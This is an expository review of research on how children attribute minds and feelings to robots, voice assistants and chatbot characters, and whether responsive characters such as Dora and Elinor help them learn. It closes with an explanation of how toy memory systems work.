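There are two reasons not to treat the 60% figure for feelings as general. First, every child had just heard the robot say that its feelings were hurt, and there was no comparison group in which the robot complied without objecting. Second, a person at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie, which made the conversation better. When the interviewer mentioned at the end that another child thought this was happening, 81% of the children disagreed.

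### Speakers that talk and vacuum cleaners that don't

Children mostly know voice assistants from home. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues (2021) interviewed children aged 6 to 10 about an assistant they already knew. According to the Digital Wellness Lab, 93% said it was smart, 65% said it could be a friend, and 83% said it was all right for someone to sell it. These answers resemble those children gave about Robovie, even though the assistant has no humanoid body and the study involved no distressing scene.

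Children are less consistent about whether an assistant is alive. For *Hey Google, Do Unicorns Exist?*, Lovato, Piper and Wartella (2019) lent smart speakers to 18 families for about two weeks and then interviewed a five- or six-year-old in each. Eleven of the 18 children said the speaker was alive, mostly because it could talk or sounded like a person. Those who said it wasn't alive called it a machine, like a robot. The interviewer offered only those two options, so a child who would have said "half" had to choose one. When asked how strongly they felt, on a scale of faces from −3 to +3, the children averaged 0.55, which is close to undecided.

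Several children thought the speaker looked things up as a person would, and one girl said it learned by using its phone, but that you couldn't see the hands. Only 11 children called it smart and 11 called it alive, while 17 called it friendly. The one exception was a boy who had tried many times to chat with the speaker and complained that its replies were unenthusiastic. A six-year-old girl taught it the names of her family and her dog, then asked it for names and other personal details 66 times, apparently to check that it still remembered.

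A five-year-old who says a smart speaker is alive because it talks may not think that it grows, as a biologist would expect of a living thing. Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg (2022) asked about such properties separately in *Exploring children’s exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations of life*. In an online survey, 143 American children aged 7 to 11 saw pictures of nine kinds of thing and ticked which they thought were alive, which could grow, which needed food or water, which moved by themselves, and which would die when old. On average, children ticked voice assistants for 0.28 of these five questions, compared with 1.87 of five about intelligence and 0.78 of five about feelings, conscience and choice. These children were older than Lovato's, so age may explain part of the difference between the studies.

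(The survey was noisy. Humans averaged only 3.73 on the biology questions, where every child ought to have given them five ticks, and the researchers discarded about half of the responses before they started.)

Speech seems to matter more than movement when children judge whether a machine has a mind. For *Minds of Machines* (2023), Flanagan and colleagues asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Alexa, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and the humanoid robot Nao. According to a summary by the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences, the children thought that Alexa could think, choose to speak and have emotions. They thought the Roomba moved by itself but had little mental life. Yet children of all ages said it was wrong to hit or yell at either one. Like the eight children in the Robovie study, they gave a moral answer that did not depend on the machine having a mind. They may have been defending the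 vacuum cleaner, the family's property or good manners in general, and a yes-or-no question about hitting cannot distinguish these reasons.

### Characters that run on language models

The characters in those studies either had an operator or could do little beyond answering single questions. Fluffo, the storytelling red panda, ran on a language model. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 23 five- and six-year-olds tell a story in a laboratory with Fluffo, with a parent, and with both together. Only two of the children had used an AI chatbot before. The researchers then asked each child what Fluffo and the parent could do, with five yes-or-no questions for each type of ability.

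| Ability | Fluffo (out of 5) | Parent (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |
| Seeing, hearing and other senses | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Having emotions | 3.57 | 4.86 |

The children rated their parents above the panda on everything, with the largest gap for emotions and the smallest for knowledge. Even so, they credited the panda with most of the emotions on the list. The researchers dropped a fifth set of questions, about wants and intentions, because the children so often didn't answer them.

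During the stories, each child wore a cap that used near-infrared light to estimate how much oxygen-rich blood was in the brain underneath. Usable recordings came from 18 children. Children who thought Fluffo could see and hear had more activity in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex when they were alone with it (a correlation of 0.68) and less when a parent joined in (−0.66). Other research links this area, which is behind the forehead, to working out what somebody else knows or intends. When children were with only the parent, activity there was unrelated to their beliefs about Fluffo. Kim and colleagues suggest that children work harder to guess what Fluffo is thinking if they believe it perceives them, and that a parent takes over some of this work by explaining odd replies.

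That idea is reasonable, and the correlation survived a correction for the number of comparisons. But with 18 children, a correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The session with both partners always came last, so the children may just have been used to Fluffo by then. The two opposite correlations are also probably not independent findings. The researchers measured each session against the average of all three, so if activity was above that average in one session, it had to be below it in another.

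The study also links higher activity alone with Fluffo to feeling scared, and this result is much weaker. The children rated their fear once, after everything was over, and 22 of them averaged 1.27 when the lowest rating was 1. From the published average and spread one can work out that only four children can have reported any fear above the lowest level, and three of those chose the next step up. One frightened child could produce most of that correlation. A sample of this size can show that five-year-olds readily attribute a mind to such a character, because nearly all of them did. It cannot show what the belief does to the brain, and it could easily miss a modest effect of the belief on how much a child talks or whom she prefers to play with. (It found neither.)

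*Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) compares a generative AI character called SmartBot with a human, Ms. Shelby. Children rated the two about equally able to think for themselves and make decisions, but thought SmartBot less able than Ms. Shelby to experience things. The Fluffo scores show the same division between thinking and feeling, though less sharply. This division may be the most useful fact about how children see these characters, because children who overrate a chatbot's judgement need a different explanation from children who worry that it is lonely.

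### How the answers change with age

Older children generally attribute less of a mind to machines, and between childhood and adulthood the belief that robots feel declines much more than the belief that they think. Reinecke and colleagues told children short illustrated stories in which a boy pushes or insults another boy, a robot or a toy bear. They asked separately about agency (abilities such as planning and self-control) and experience (states such as fear and hunger). On a scale from 0 to 3, children aged 4 to 13 gave the robot 2.19 for agency, almost the same as they gave the boy, and 1.75 for experience. Adults who heard the same stories gave the robot 1.79 for agency and 0.34 for experience.

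In a second group of 148 children, aged 5 to 10, the change had already begun. The older children attributed less experience and, to a lesser extent, less agency to the robot, and found it more acceptable to hurt the robot. How much children thought the robot could feel predicted this judgement better than how much they thought it could reason. The pattern for voice assistants is similar. In a 2023 study by Andries and Robertson, reported by Live Science, 68% of 8-year-olds but only 37% of 11-year-olds thought it would be wrong to throw away a broken Alexa.

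Belief in a machine's intelligence changes less consistently with age. In the Robovie study it fell as children got older. In Festerling's survey, 9- to 11-year-olds considered voice assistants more intelligent than 7- and 8-year-olds did. Kahn and colleagues cite older research in which 5-year-olds denied that a robot has a brain, while 7- and 11-year-olds said it has one, though not quite a human one. Learning how machines work can apparently raise a child's opinion of them as well as lower it. Girouard (2021), in *Is the Device Always Right?*, found something similar for trust. Four- and 5-year-olds trusted an unfamiliar voice assistant to know personal facts about the researcher, while 7- and 8-year-olds trusted it on science and culture, which such a device is much more likely to know about.

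The Digital Wellness Lab mentions a possible turning point at around seven, when children get better at separating fantasy from reality, but adds that nobody has established a clear cut-off. The Robovie figures suggest there isn't one, since the 9- and 12-year-olds hardly differed and almost half of the 15-year-olds still thought the robot had feelings. *Young Children's Perception and Interaction with Intelligent Agents* (2026), a review of 80 studies of children aged 3 to 8, lists humanlike design and earlier experience with such machines as influences alongside age, and notes that most of the samples were Western and fairly similar to one another.

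Language models may also change the age trend. In the SmartBot study, older children attributed as much agency and experience to the character as younger ones did. The researchers suggest that a character without a body is harder to distinguish from a person, which delays the usual decline with age. One study without an age effect is weak evidence for this, particularly as the decline does appear with Alexa, which has hardly more of a body than a chatbot. Showing the same children a robot and a chatbot would be a better test. Following children over several years would also help. Nearly all of this research compares children of different ages at one moment, so a difference between 8- and 15-year-olds may partly reflect the machines each group grew up with.

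### A new kind of thing, or a game?

Kahn and colleagues propose an explanation for the 38% who would not say whether Robovie was living. They think children are forming a new category for things that are neither living beings nor ordinary objects, rather than being confused about robots, and may keep this category as adults. They compare the question to showing people something orange and asking whether it is red or yellow. The researchers call their explanation highly speculative. Festerling and colleagues call it the "new ontological category hypothesis" and contrast it with the more conventional expectation that children's mixed answers will fade as they learn what machines are.

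Several findings fit the proposal that children see talking machines as a category of their own. Children attribute intelligence to these machines but not biology, and friendship but not rights. According to Live Science, when Andries and Robertson offered a choice of categories for smart speakers, about 80% of children picked "AI", 15% "object" and 1% "human". But the researchers supplied the label "AI", and a child can pick it without a settled idea of what it covers. Festerling's scores also raise a problem for the proposal, because talking machines should then stand apart from other electronics. Assistants scored 1.87 for intelligence and 0.78 for psychology, while smartphones scored 2.48 and 0.62. Humanoid robots did not score clearly higher than computers for intelligence or than assistants for psychology. The children may have been using a less novel category, clever machines in general.

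The rival reading is that children are pretending. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued that a robot depicts a person, as a character in a play does. An audience can weep for King Lear while knowing that he is played by an actor. On this view, a child who comforts a robot is taking part in the pretense.

Kahn and colleagues give three reasons to think the children were not just pretending. The children kept to their answers for an hour, even when the interviewer challenged them. Their behavior matched what they said. And for her dissertation, Rachel Severson asked 7- and 10-year-olds who had attributed some quality to an object whether they were pretending. They said they were pretending about a stuffed dog, but not about Pleo, a robot dinosaur.

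The first two replies are not very strong, since children can keep up a game for longer than an hour and a good pretender acts the part as well as speaking it. Severson's question is much better because it directly addresses whether the child is pretending, but the answer's meaning depends on what the child is agreeing to. One of the questions was whether she had to pretend that Pleo could feel being touched. If the dinosaur moves when she strokes it, she can truthfully say no without believing that it has an inner life.

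Reinecke and colleagues tested whether children would give up part of a prize for a robot, as a child who only pretends that the robot matters should not. They gave 151 children four tokens at a time, which the children could exchange for a prize or share with a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. The children gave the robot significantly more than the rock and not significantly less than the boy, and those who attributed more of a mind to a recipient tended to give it more. But some children also gave tokens to the rock, and they may have wanted to look generous because the experimenter was watching. In the first experiment, children rated the toy bear's hurt at 2.04 on a scale from 0 to 3 after a boy had pushed or insulted it, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant this literally. Reinecke and colleagues leave open whether the children were pretending.

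Fluffo's high scores are open to the same doubt. The researchers introduced the panda as a fictional character from the nearby mountains and encouraged the children to ask it questions, for instance about its favourite food. A child who then says that Fluffo can be happy might be correctly describing the panda in the story rather than the software.

Children can both believe and pretend. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, identifies eight studies in which children knew that the chatbot was a machine and suspended disbelief to play with it. In twelve, children explained technical faults by giving the chatbot a personality or human motives. This mix of belief and pretence seems closer to what most parents have seen than either one alone. The findings also suggest that the mix varies with the question. A child who says that a chatbot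 knows a lot is probably stating a belief, and a partly true one. If she says it would be sad in a closet, she may believe it, be playing, or never have needed to decide.

### Whether a bond needs a false belief

van Straten, Peter and Kühne (2019), in *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, report a worry among researchers that robots deceive children about whether the relationship is genuine, and that this could harm them emotionally. The worry would be simplest to deal with if the bond rested on the mistake, because correcting the mistake would then end the bond.

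The evidence suggests that seeing a character as a friend doesn't usually depend on believing it has feelings. Of the 15-year-olds in the Robovie study, 43% said the robot had feelings, but 60% said it could be their friend and 52% might have gone to it for comfort. At least five of the thirty therefore thought it could be a friend without saying that it had feelings. They had known it for only 15 minutes, so their answers show what they thought possible, not an actual bond. Evidence from adults is similar. Kahn and colleagues describe a study of online forums for owners of AIBO, a robot dog, in which 75% of the posts treated it as a piece of technology and 59% as a social being. People who discuss a robot's features on a forum are very unlikely to mistake it for an animal, yet one owner who had bought the dog out of interest in the technology came to count it as part of the family.

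A false belief can still change how a child behaves. If she thinks her rocket suffers when she switches it off, she may stay up with it, and that would be a reason to correct her even if she went on loving it. Some important mistakes are not about the character's mind. More than half of the children said they could trust Robovie with a secret, and four in five rejected the idea that a person was controlling it. In fact, an operator was controlling it and would have heard any secret they told it in the laboratory.

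## Replies that fit what the child says, and learning

A child does not have to believe that a character has feelings to learn from it. Researchers have mostly studied two ways a character might teach her more than a plain recording does. She may trust a figure she already knows, and so pay attention to it and believe it. The character may also give replies that fit what she says, which draw answers out of her and correct the wrong ones. The best experiments on trust used toddlers and ordinary videos, while the best ones on fitting replies used children of about four to seven, so the two lines of research only partly overlap.

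### Elmo, an unknown puppet and some cups

A 21-month-old who watches someone on a screen fit small cups inside larger ones may not be able to do it with real cups afterwards. This is a problem with transfer, which means using something learned with a character in a different setting, such as with physical objects. Researchers at Georgetown University tested whether a familiar character would help. They randomly assigned 48 toddlers to three groups. One group watched a video of Elmo, the *Sesame Street* puppet, putting cups in order of size and nesting them. Another watched an unfamiliar puppet called DoDo do the same, and the third saw no video.

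According to The Toy Book's *New Study Says Elmo Helps Toddlers’ Early Learning Skills*, the Elmo group did significantly better with their own cups than either other group. DoDo had the same Elmo-like voice, so the voice cannot explain the difference.

Trust is one possible explanation. In Children's Digital Media Center's *Toddlers Learn Early Math Skill from Elmo* (2012), Sandra Calvert, one of the researchers, calls Elmo a trusted "friend". *When Seeing Is Better than Doing* describes another theory, based on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. A toddler who has never seen DoDo has to work out what he is, which leaves less attention for the cups. She already knows Elmo, so she can concentrate on what he is doing. Both theories predict that toddlers will learn more from Elmo than from DoDo. A character whom toddlers know well but dislike would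 better distinguish between the theories, though one may be hard to find.

The Georgetown researchers next tried to create the familiarity themselves, which removes other differences between Elmo and DoDo, such as Elmo being the more appealing puppet. According to the Children's Digital Media Center's *Recently Completed STEM Studies*, one group of toddlers spent three months, starting at 18 months old, watching videos of an unfamiliar character and playing with it as a toy. At 21 months they watched the character demonstrate the cups on screen. A second group saw only the demonstration, and a third saw nothing. Only the toddlers who already knew the character did significantly better than those who had seen nothing.

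That is good evidence that time with a character can help a toddler learn from it, because the researchers decided who got the time. The evidence is a little weaker than it sounds because the reported comparisons are with the group that saw nothing, and two groups can differ little from each other even if only one of them passes that test. The three months may also have taught the toddlers more generally that things on a screen can have counterparts in the playroom.

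The researchers measured the bond by how much toddlers nurtured the character. Among the toddlers who had played with it, those who nurtured it more did better with the cups. The researchers found the same link in a later study with interactive toys. But they did not assign toddlers to nurture more or less. Feeding a puppet is also pretend play, and a toddler who is ahead in pretend play may be ahead with cups as well.

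Studies have found mixed results on whether toddlers learn better from a speaker who responds to them. In *Let's Chat*, researchers taught a new word for a toy to 132 toddlers aged 24 or 30 months. The speaker was either in the room or on video, and either responded to the child or did not. A summary by the World Economic Forum (2019) reports that both age groups learned the word from a responsive person in the room, and the older toddlers also learned it from an unresponsive one. Neither group learned it from video, even when the speaker responded to them. Georgene Troseth, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, explains that toddlers do not regard a flat image of a person as real or relevant to them. However, Calvert and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which young children did learn better from an on-screen adult who responded.

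### Dora's adding game

Most four-year-olds will happily talk to a screen. In the three Dora experiments, run between late 2015 and 2017, Calvert and colleagues used this willingness to teach the add-1 rule, that adding one to a number gives the next number up. The 217 children came from child-care centres around Washington, DC, and nearly all had college-educated parents. They helped Dora collect things for her cousin Diego's birthday party. For example, three balloons travelled along a conveyor belt and dropped into a grocery bag, then one more followed, and Dora asked what three and one make. If the child took too long to answer, Swiper the fox grabbed the balloons.

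A child who missed a problem got help in up to three steps. First, the balloons came past again, more slowly and flashing. If she still missed it, they came one at a time while Dora counted with her, pausing so that the child could say each number first. If that failed, Dora's monkey friend Boots told the child the answer, and she could then give it and move on. The hidden operator chose Dora's responses from a menu of keys.

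| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who finished the game | 50 | 94 | 73 |
| Left out because they already knew the rule | 12 | 30 | 22 |
| Versions compared | One version only | Dora, or a woman's voice with no character | Dora who replied to answers, or Dora who moved on regardless |
| Speed in the game | 5.66 seconds faster per point of friendship | No difference between versions | Not comparable |
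| Extra transfer problems solved, out of four | Not tested | 0.49 with Dora | 0.68 with replies |

In Study 1, the researchers compared each child's score on the four-item friendship scale with the average time the child took to answer Dora's questions correctly, including any time spent on help. Among children of the same age who talked to Dora equally often, each extra point on the scale was associated with a correct answer 5.66 seconds sooner.

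If a five-year-old girl and a five-year-old boy answer the same number of questions, but she gives Dora an average of 4.0 and he gives Dora 3.0, the model predicts that she will solve each problem 5.66 seconds sooner. Over the game's 16 problems, that adds up to about 90 seconds, in a game that took the average child 13 minutes. The estimate has a standard error of 2.15 seconds, so the plausible range is about 1.3 to 10 seconds a problem, or 20 seconds to over two and a half minutes in all. When Calvert and colleagues repeated the analysis with 57 children from the later studies, the figure fell to 3.48 seconds. In the 12-problem version of the game they played, the girl's lead would be about 42 seconds.

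This prediction compares two different children, so it does not mean that the boy would speed up by 90 seconds if someone made him fonder of Dora. A one-point gap between two children is also within the friendship scale's margin of error, so the girl may not like Dora more than he does.

Study 2 removed Dora from some children's games. These children saw the same shop and conveyor belt, but heard an off-screen woman who did not sound like Dora. She still replied to what they said, because the operator was still there. Children reached correct answers about as fast with the voice as with Dora. The groups differed afterwards on four transfer problems, such as when an experimenter put three real stickers in a bag, added one more and asked how many there were. Children who had played with Dora solved 0.49 more of these problems on average than children who had heard the other voice, with a margin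 of error from almost zero to nearly one problem.

In Study 3, every child saw Dora. For half of them, she replied as before. For the others, she asked the same questions but gave no feedback, and if a child stayed silent, she announced that it was time for a new bag. The children who got replies solved, on average, 0.68 more of the four transfer problems, a difference of about 17 percentage points.

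They also talked more about the arithmetic. They answered 92% of Dora's number questions, compared with 70% in the other group. Calvert and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the benefit came through this extra talk. The calculation multiplies two steps. Having a Dora who replied raised the share of number questions answered by 0.19 (19 percentage points, after allowing for small talk), and going from answering none of the questions to answering all of them went with 1.32 more transfer problems solved:

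0.19 × 1.32 ≈ 0.25

The total benefit in this analysis was 0.65 problems, so the extra talk accounts for a little under two-fifths of it. That estimate has a large error and assumes that talking caused the learning, but a child who finds the sums easy will also answer more questions.

### Whether the friendship did the teaching

Georgetown University's *Study Finds Children's Math Learning Improves by Interacting with Intelligent Characters* (2019) suggests that children's feelings for the character Dora, along with their talk about arithmetic, helped them master early maths. The experiments give much stronger evidence for the effect of the talk than of the feelings, because the researchers decided which children got a responsive Dora but only measured how much each child liked her.

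Children who like Dora differ from other children in ways that could make them faster. They have probably watched more of the programme, and *When Seeing Is Better than Doing* notes that children familiar with a programme understand its format, including prompts to answer questions. A fan of Dora may therefore know when it is her turn to speak. She may also be more confident with adults and games in general. The children took no arithmetic test beforehand, so the analysis cannot account for how much arithmetic each child already knew.

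In Study 2, each point of friendship with Dora was associated with answers that were 2.59 seconds faster, a result just short of statistical significance. The paper reports only this combined figure for both versions of the game, though 34 of the 64 children in the analysis never saw Dora in the game. Separate figures for the two groups would have been a useful check. The case that friendship helped children answer faster would be much stronger if the score predicted speed only for those who played with Dora. If it predicted speed just as well for the others, it would reflect something about the child, since Dora was not there to teach them.

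The evidence on transfer has a similar gap. Calvert and colleagues conclude that the friendship score predicted transfer, but they report no transfer analysis that includes the score. They infer the role of the bond from Study 2, where children did better with the character than without her. But the condition without the character also lacked her voice, her friends, the thieving fox and the story about Diego, so a game with an unfamiliar cartoon girl might have worked equally well. The Elmo experiment was simple, but it included an unfamiliar character, which makes it better evidence that familiarity matters.

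In the friendship theory's favor, the true link with speed could be stronger than 5.66 seconds a point, because random error in a scale usually makes a real relationship look weaker. The link also reappeared in the combined sample from the later studies. Something about the children who like Dora makes them quicker, and it could reasonably be the bond.

The link between speed and talk about numbers comes at least partly from how speed was measured. When a child said nothing in Study 1, the operator waited about seven seconds before moving on, and that wait added to the child's time. Children who talked more were therefore bound to look faster, whatever they knew about adding.

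Excluding children who already knew the rule was sensible, because they had nothing to learn. But it could have skewed the results, because the researchers identified these children by their perfect scores in the game itself, after assigning everyone to a version. Fortunately, they excluded equal numbers from each group, 15 per group in Study 2 and 11 per group in Study 3. Because of the exclusions, the results apply only to children who are still learning the rule, and the samples were small, so Study 3's main finding is based on about fifty children.

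Study 3 is the strongest of the three experiments, because the researchers assigned the replies at random and measured the result with real objects. But the two groups also differed in how much help and practice they got. A child whose Dora replied could try again after a mistake, watch the balloons a second time and hear the correct answer, while a child in the other group had one attempt at each problem. Among the children in the analysis, those with the responsive Dora played for 9.7 minutes on average and the others for 7.2. So some of the 0.68 may be due to correction, some to the extra two and a half minutes of practice, and some to the experience of having Dora listen. One child was delighted to discover that Dora was talking to her, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that delight from the effect of extra practice.

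This may not matter much to a parent or teacher, because a character that listens can offer all three. But it matters a lot for the claim that children learn because the character is a social partner, since a dull program with flashing balloons and a second attempt might have produced much of the same benefit. In Study 2, children also did about as well with the woman's voice as with Dora during the game.

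### Small talk and rapport

Dora also made small talk, asking the children how old they were and what else Diego's party needed. In every analysis, children who joined in more did not solve the sums any faster or do any better on the transfer problems.

However, every version of the game included small talk, so the experiments compare children who chatted more with children who chatted less. They do not show what would happen if Dora went straight to the sums. Dora's question about balloons might put a shy child more at ease even if the child never answers it.

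Justine Cassell has found that social talk goes with learning. Her article *Artificial Intelligence for a Social World* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019) describes an experiment from Samantha Finkelstein's doctoral research. African American second and third graders from low-income families worked on science tasks with an animated child, or "virtual peer", over five weeks. With some children, the virtual peer always spoke mainstream school English. With others, it spoke African American Vernacular English while they worked through the task together, then switched to school English to practise presenting the results to a teacher.

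Children who worked with the peer that switched dialects used more of the talk that science teachers want, such as forming hypotheses and citing evidence. The increase was larger for children with lower reading scores. Further analysis suggested that it came from the greater rapport the children felt, a sense of being in sync with the other person, rather than from the dialect itself. The researchers measured rapport partly with one of Calvert's questionnaires and partly by asking ordinary people to judge 30-second clips of the children at work.

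Calvert discusses the disagreement in *Socializing Artificial Intelligence*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She suggests that small talk may help a child get to know a new character, whereas children already have a relationship with Dora. Some of Cassell's other research makes this plausible. When teenagers tutored each other in algebra, friends who teased and insulted each other learned more, while strangers who did so learned less. Strangers did better when the tutor softened criticism, for instance by saying that their partner "kinda might want to" add five to both sides. No machine took part, so the research shows only that the same remark can work differently depending on the relationship between two people.

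A simpler explanation is that the two teams studied different things. Calvert and colleagues describe Finkelstein's virtual peer as using dialect for small talk, but in Cassell's own account, the peer used it to brainstorm about the science task. Thinking aloud about an experiment in the language the child uses at home is part of doing the experiment, whereas a question about balloon colours is unrelated to adding one. The teams also measured different outcomes, scientific talk in one case and correct test answers in the other.

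Finkelstein's experiment shares a weakness with the Dora studies. The researchers assigned the dialect but not the rapport, so a child may have felt more in sync with her partner because she was doing well at the task.

### Elinor asks about honey and snakes

The operator behind the screen understood four-year-olds far better than most software of the time. Ying Xu, Mark Warschauer and their colleagues replaced the operator with a program. They worked with PBS KIDS, the American public media service for children, to make conversational episodes of its science cartoon *Elinor Wonders Why*. At certain points Elinor asked the child a question, and the program sorted the answer into one of several prepared categories, each with a prewritten reply. When Elinor asked how her cardboard car had become faster, for example, the categories included a change of shape, colour or engine.

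In the first trial, reported in *Contingent interaction with a television character promotes children's science learning and engagement* (2022), Xu, Vigil and colleagues showed 77 children aged four to six an episode about how bees make honey. Half saw the ordinary broadcast and half the conversational version. The children took part from home because of the pandemic. On a science test straight afterwards, the conversational group scored 16.0 out of 28 and the broadcast group 13.5. The difference had a p-value of 0.07, or 0.05 after adjusting for age, English and experience with voice assistants, so the evidence for a real effect is borderline.

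After the episode in the same trial, children rated Elinor on whether they wanted to be her friend, whether she was good at solving problems and whether she understood them. Those who had talked with her rated her more responsive than those who had not (4.0 versus 2.8 out of 6), but the two groups were about equally attached to her (2.82 and 2.81 out of 4). Greater affection therefore can't easily explain any benefit to learning, at least after a single viewing. Xu and colleagues suggest that affection might grow with repeated viewing, which the trial could not test.

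The children who talked with Elinor also smiled and laughed more, and looked at the screen less, 74% of the time instead of 87%. They tended to look up or towards a family member while thinking of an answer. (A designer who used eye contact with the screen as the measure of engagement would have concluded that the conversation was a failure.)

A comparison with ordinary television cannot separate the effect of Elinor's replies from that of her questions. The conversational episode was also four minutes longer. The team therefore ran a larger, preregistered trial, with the analysis plan published in advance. Xu, He and colleagues tested 246 children at a charter school in the western United States, as reported in *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children’s Science Learning from Television Shows*. Nearly all the children were Hispanic or Latino, and their average age was about six. Each child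 watched two episodes, one about making a cardboard car go faster and one about why snakes shed their skin.

This time there was a third version besides the broadcast and conversational ones. It used pseudo-conversation, as *Dora the Explorer* does, with a fixed ten-second wait after each question. The children took a test immediately after each episode, and their average totals out of 45 were 28.4 for conversation, 26.9 for pseudo-conversation and 25.1 for the broadcast.

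After adjustment for age, language and earlier science knowledge, children in the conversational group scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who saw the broadcast, and children in the pseudo-conversation group scored 0.17 higher. So about half of the benefit came from asking questions and waiting, which children's television has done for decades without AI.

The remaining gap between conversation and pseudo-conversation, which depends on contingent replies, was 0.16 standard deviations. This is about 1.3 points out of 45, on a test where most correct answers without prompting earned two points. The p-value was 0.046 when Xu and colleagues excluded four children with very low scores, and 0.06 when they included them. These values fall on either side of the conventional 0.05 threshold, but the results are practically the same. The benefit of contingent replies is probably real and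 small, and it could be close to zero.

On questions that asked children to apply an idea to a new situation, the gap was 0.15 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The advantage over the broadcast was clearer, at 0.36. Dora's replies had seemed to help transfer more, but the unresponsive Dora gave no feedback, which is a less demanding comparison than a character who says something encouraging. Dora's transfer test also used the same four sums as the game, with stickers in place of balloons, which is a smaller step than applying a principle from a cardboard car to something else.

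Replies had a more obvious effect on how willing the children were to talk. At the first question, the two groups answered about equally often. After that, if Elinor replied properly, the odds that a child would answer rose by about 5% with each question. Over ten questions, that rise multiplies the odds by about one and a half. If she did not reply properly, the odds fell slightly. Children seem to notice fairly quickly whether anyone is listening. In the pseudo-conversation, many finished speaking well before the ten seconds were up, then repeated themselves, apparently thinking that Elinor hadn't heard.

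Timing alone may explain much of children's willingness to answer a character. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment with *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse* in which Mickey praised every answer. When he did so after ten seconds, as in the broadcast, children answered 35% of his questions. When a hidden operator pressed a button to make him respond as soon as the child had finished speaking, they answered 73%. In the same research, making Mickey's reply fit the content of the answer did not increase the response rate further.

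The content of a reply matters more when the character is correcting a child. When a child got something wrong, Elinor offered a choice of answers or a clue. To help with the snake, she might recall a friend whose old shirt had become too tight. With this help, the share of correct answers rose from 45% to 54%. If the child was still wrong, Elinor explained the answer. The pseudo-conversation left out these explanations, so children with a responsive character also received more information, as in the third Dora experiment. A fourth version, in which Elinor gave every child the correct answer after a pause, would show how much listening adds.

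Research with parents also suggests that children learn more from replies that fit what they say. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which parents learned to ask questions while their preschoolers watched videos that taught new words. Children learned most when the parents also corrected their answers, less when the parents asked and responded only in general terms, and least when the parents did not talk about the video.

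### Newer characters and lasting learning

*Examining Children’s Scientific Misconceptions from an Educational Video*, presented at a conference in 2026, extended the Elinor method by comparing an AI Elinor with a human conversation partner, the broadcast and pseudo-conversation. The 124 children, aged four to seven, watched the episode about snakes. Those who talked with the AI showed the fewest misconceptions. This does not necessarily mean that they learned more than the children who talked with a person, because a child who says little about snakes will also express few misconceptions. In earlier storybook research summarised by Xu and colleagues, AI and human partners helped comprehension about equally, although children talked less to the AI.

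Another study from 2026, *AI and the Developing Child*, combines the two lines of research by measuring trust, enjoyment and closeness alongside comprehension. It tested the same three versions of Elinor with 240 children aged three to six. This design can show whether a responsive character increases both the bond and the learning in the same children, but not that one causes the other.

A trial described in Overdeck Family Foundation's *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Enhanced Interactive STEM Media* tests the conversational episodes in the homes of about 200 children aged four to eight. Home is a more realistic setting than a quiet room at school, where an experimenter can guide a wandering child back to her seat. But the trial compares the episodes with standard broadcasts, so it will not separate the effect of the replies from the effect of the questions.

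This research provides little evidence yet about learning from a generative AI toy. In the two completed trials, Elinor used AI to interpret children's answers but spoke only lines that people had written, and science advisers had checked the dialogue in the larger trial. The scripted lines limited the harm when the software misheard a child, whereas a toy built on a language model has no such list of safe replies. In the first trial, the software put 86% of all answers in the right category, and 80% of those from four-year-olds. Every mistake was a failure to recognise a valid answer, and Elinor then gave a general response.

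A language model's great advantage is that it can respond to answers no scriptwriter expected. If a child says that the car went faster because it was less scared of the wind, a good reply would start from that interesting idea. Elinor could only sort the answer into a category or ask again. Whether a language model's flexibility helps children learn will depend on whether the character corrects them. A toy that warmly praises every answer would still be close to the pseudo-conversation, however well its praise fits the child's words.

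Slow replies could also be a problem. The Mickey experiment suggests that children talk more when the reply comes as soon as they finish speaking, so some children will probably repeat themselves or give up if a toy responds slowly. *ELLA* (2026) is about a social robot that uses generative AI to support early language development at home, where siblings, snacks and the television would distract children during such delays.

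The largest gap in the evidence is how long the learning lasts. Children solved the sticker problems right after the game in the Dora experiments, and took the test right after the episode in both Elinor trials. A responsive Elinor had often just repeated the correct explanation, which gives her viewers an advantage on an immediate test that could disappear within a week. The advantage might also grow, since practice in recalling an answer often helps people remember it later. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much the children retained. Their larger trial already involved four sessions with each child at a single school, and a short fifth session a few weeks later would have largely answered the question.

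## Memory, fading novelty and the end of the bond

Most of the learning experiments lasted only a few short sessions, but a child may keep a toy for years. Whether the bond lasts that long may depend partly on whether the character can use what the child told it in earlier conversations.

### A lost tooth on Monday

A toy can seem to remember a child because a program saves some details and later adds them to the language model's prompt.

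Suppose a six-year-old tells her plush rocket on Monday, "My tooth came out at lunch." The toy needs no memory system for the next few minutes, because the prompt contains the last few turns of the conversation. If she then mentions the tooth fairy, her remark about the tooth is still in the prompt.

Once those turns drop out of the prompt, the detail is lost unless the program has saved it. A common method is to have a language model read the transcript and list any facts worth keeping. The model might write a short note, such as "lost a front tooth on Monday", which the program saves in a database under the child's profile.

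On Tuesday the girl says hello. The program searches its notes about her, typically favouring recent ones or those close in meaning to what she just said, and copies a few into the prompt. The model receives its standing instructions, the note about her tooth and the greeting, which together make it likely to generate a question about the tooth fairy. The girl may well conclude that the rocket was wondering about her tooth all night, although the system did nothing between the two conversations.

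Every step can go wrong. The note can record her brother's lost tooth as hers, or the search can miss the right note, especially if the designers keep prompts short so that replies come quickly. Even an accurate note goes out of date, and a toy may still ask about the gap after the new tooth has grown in.

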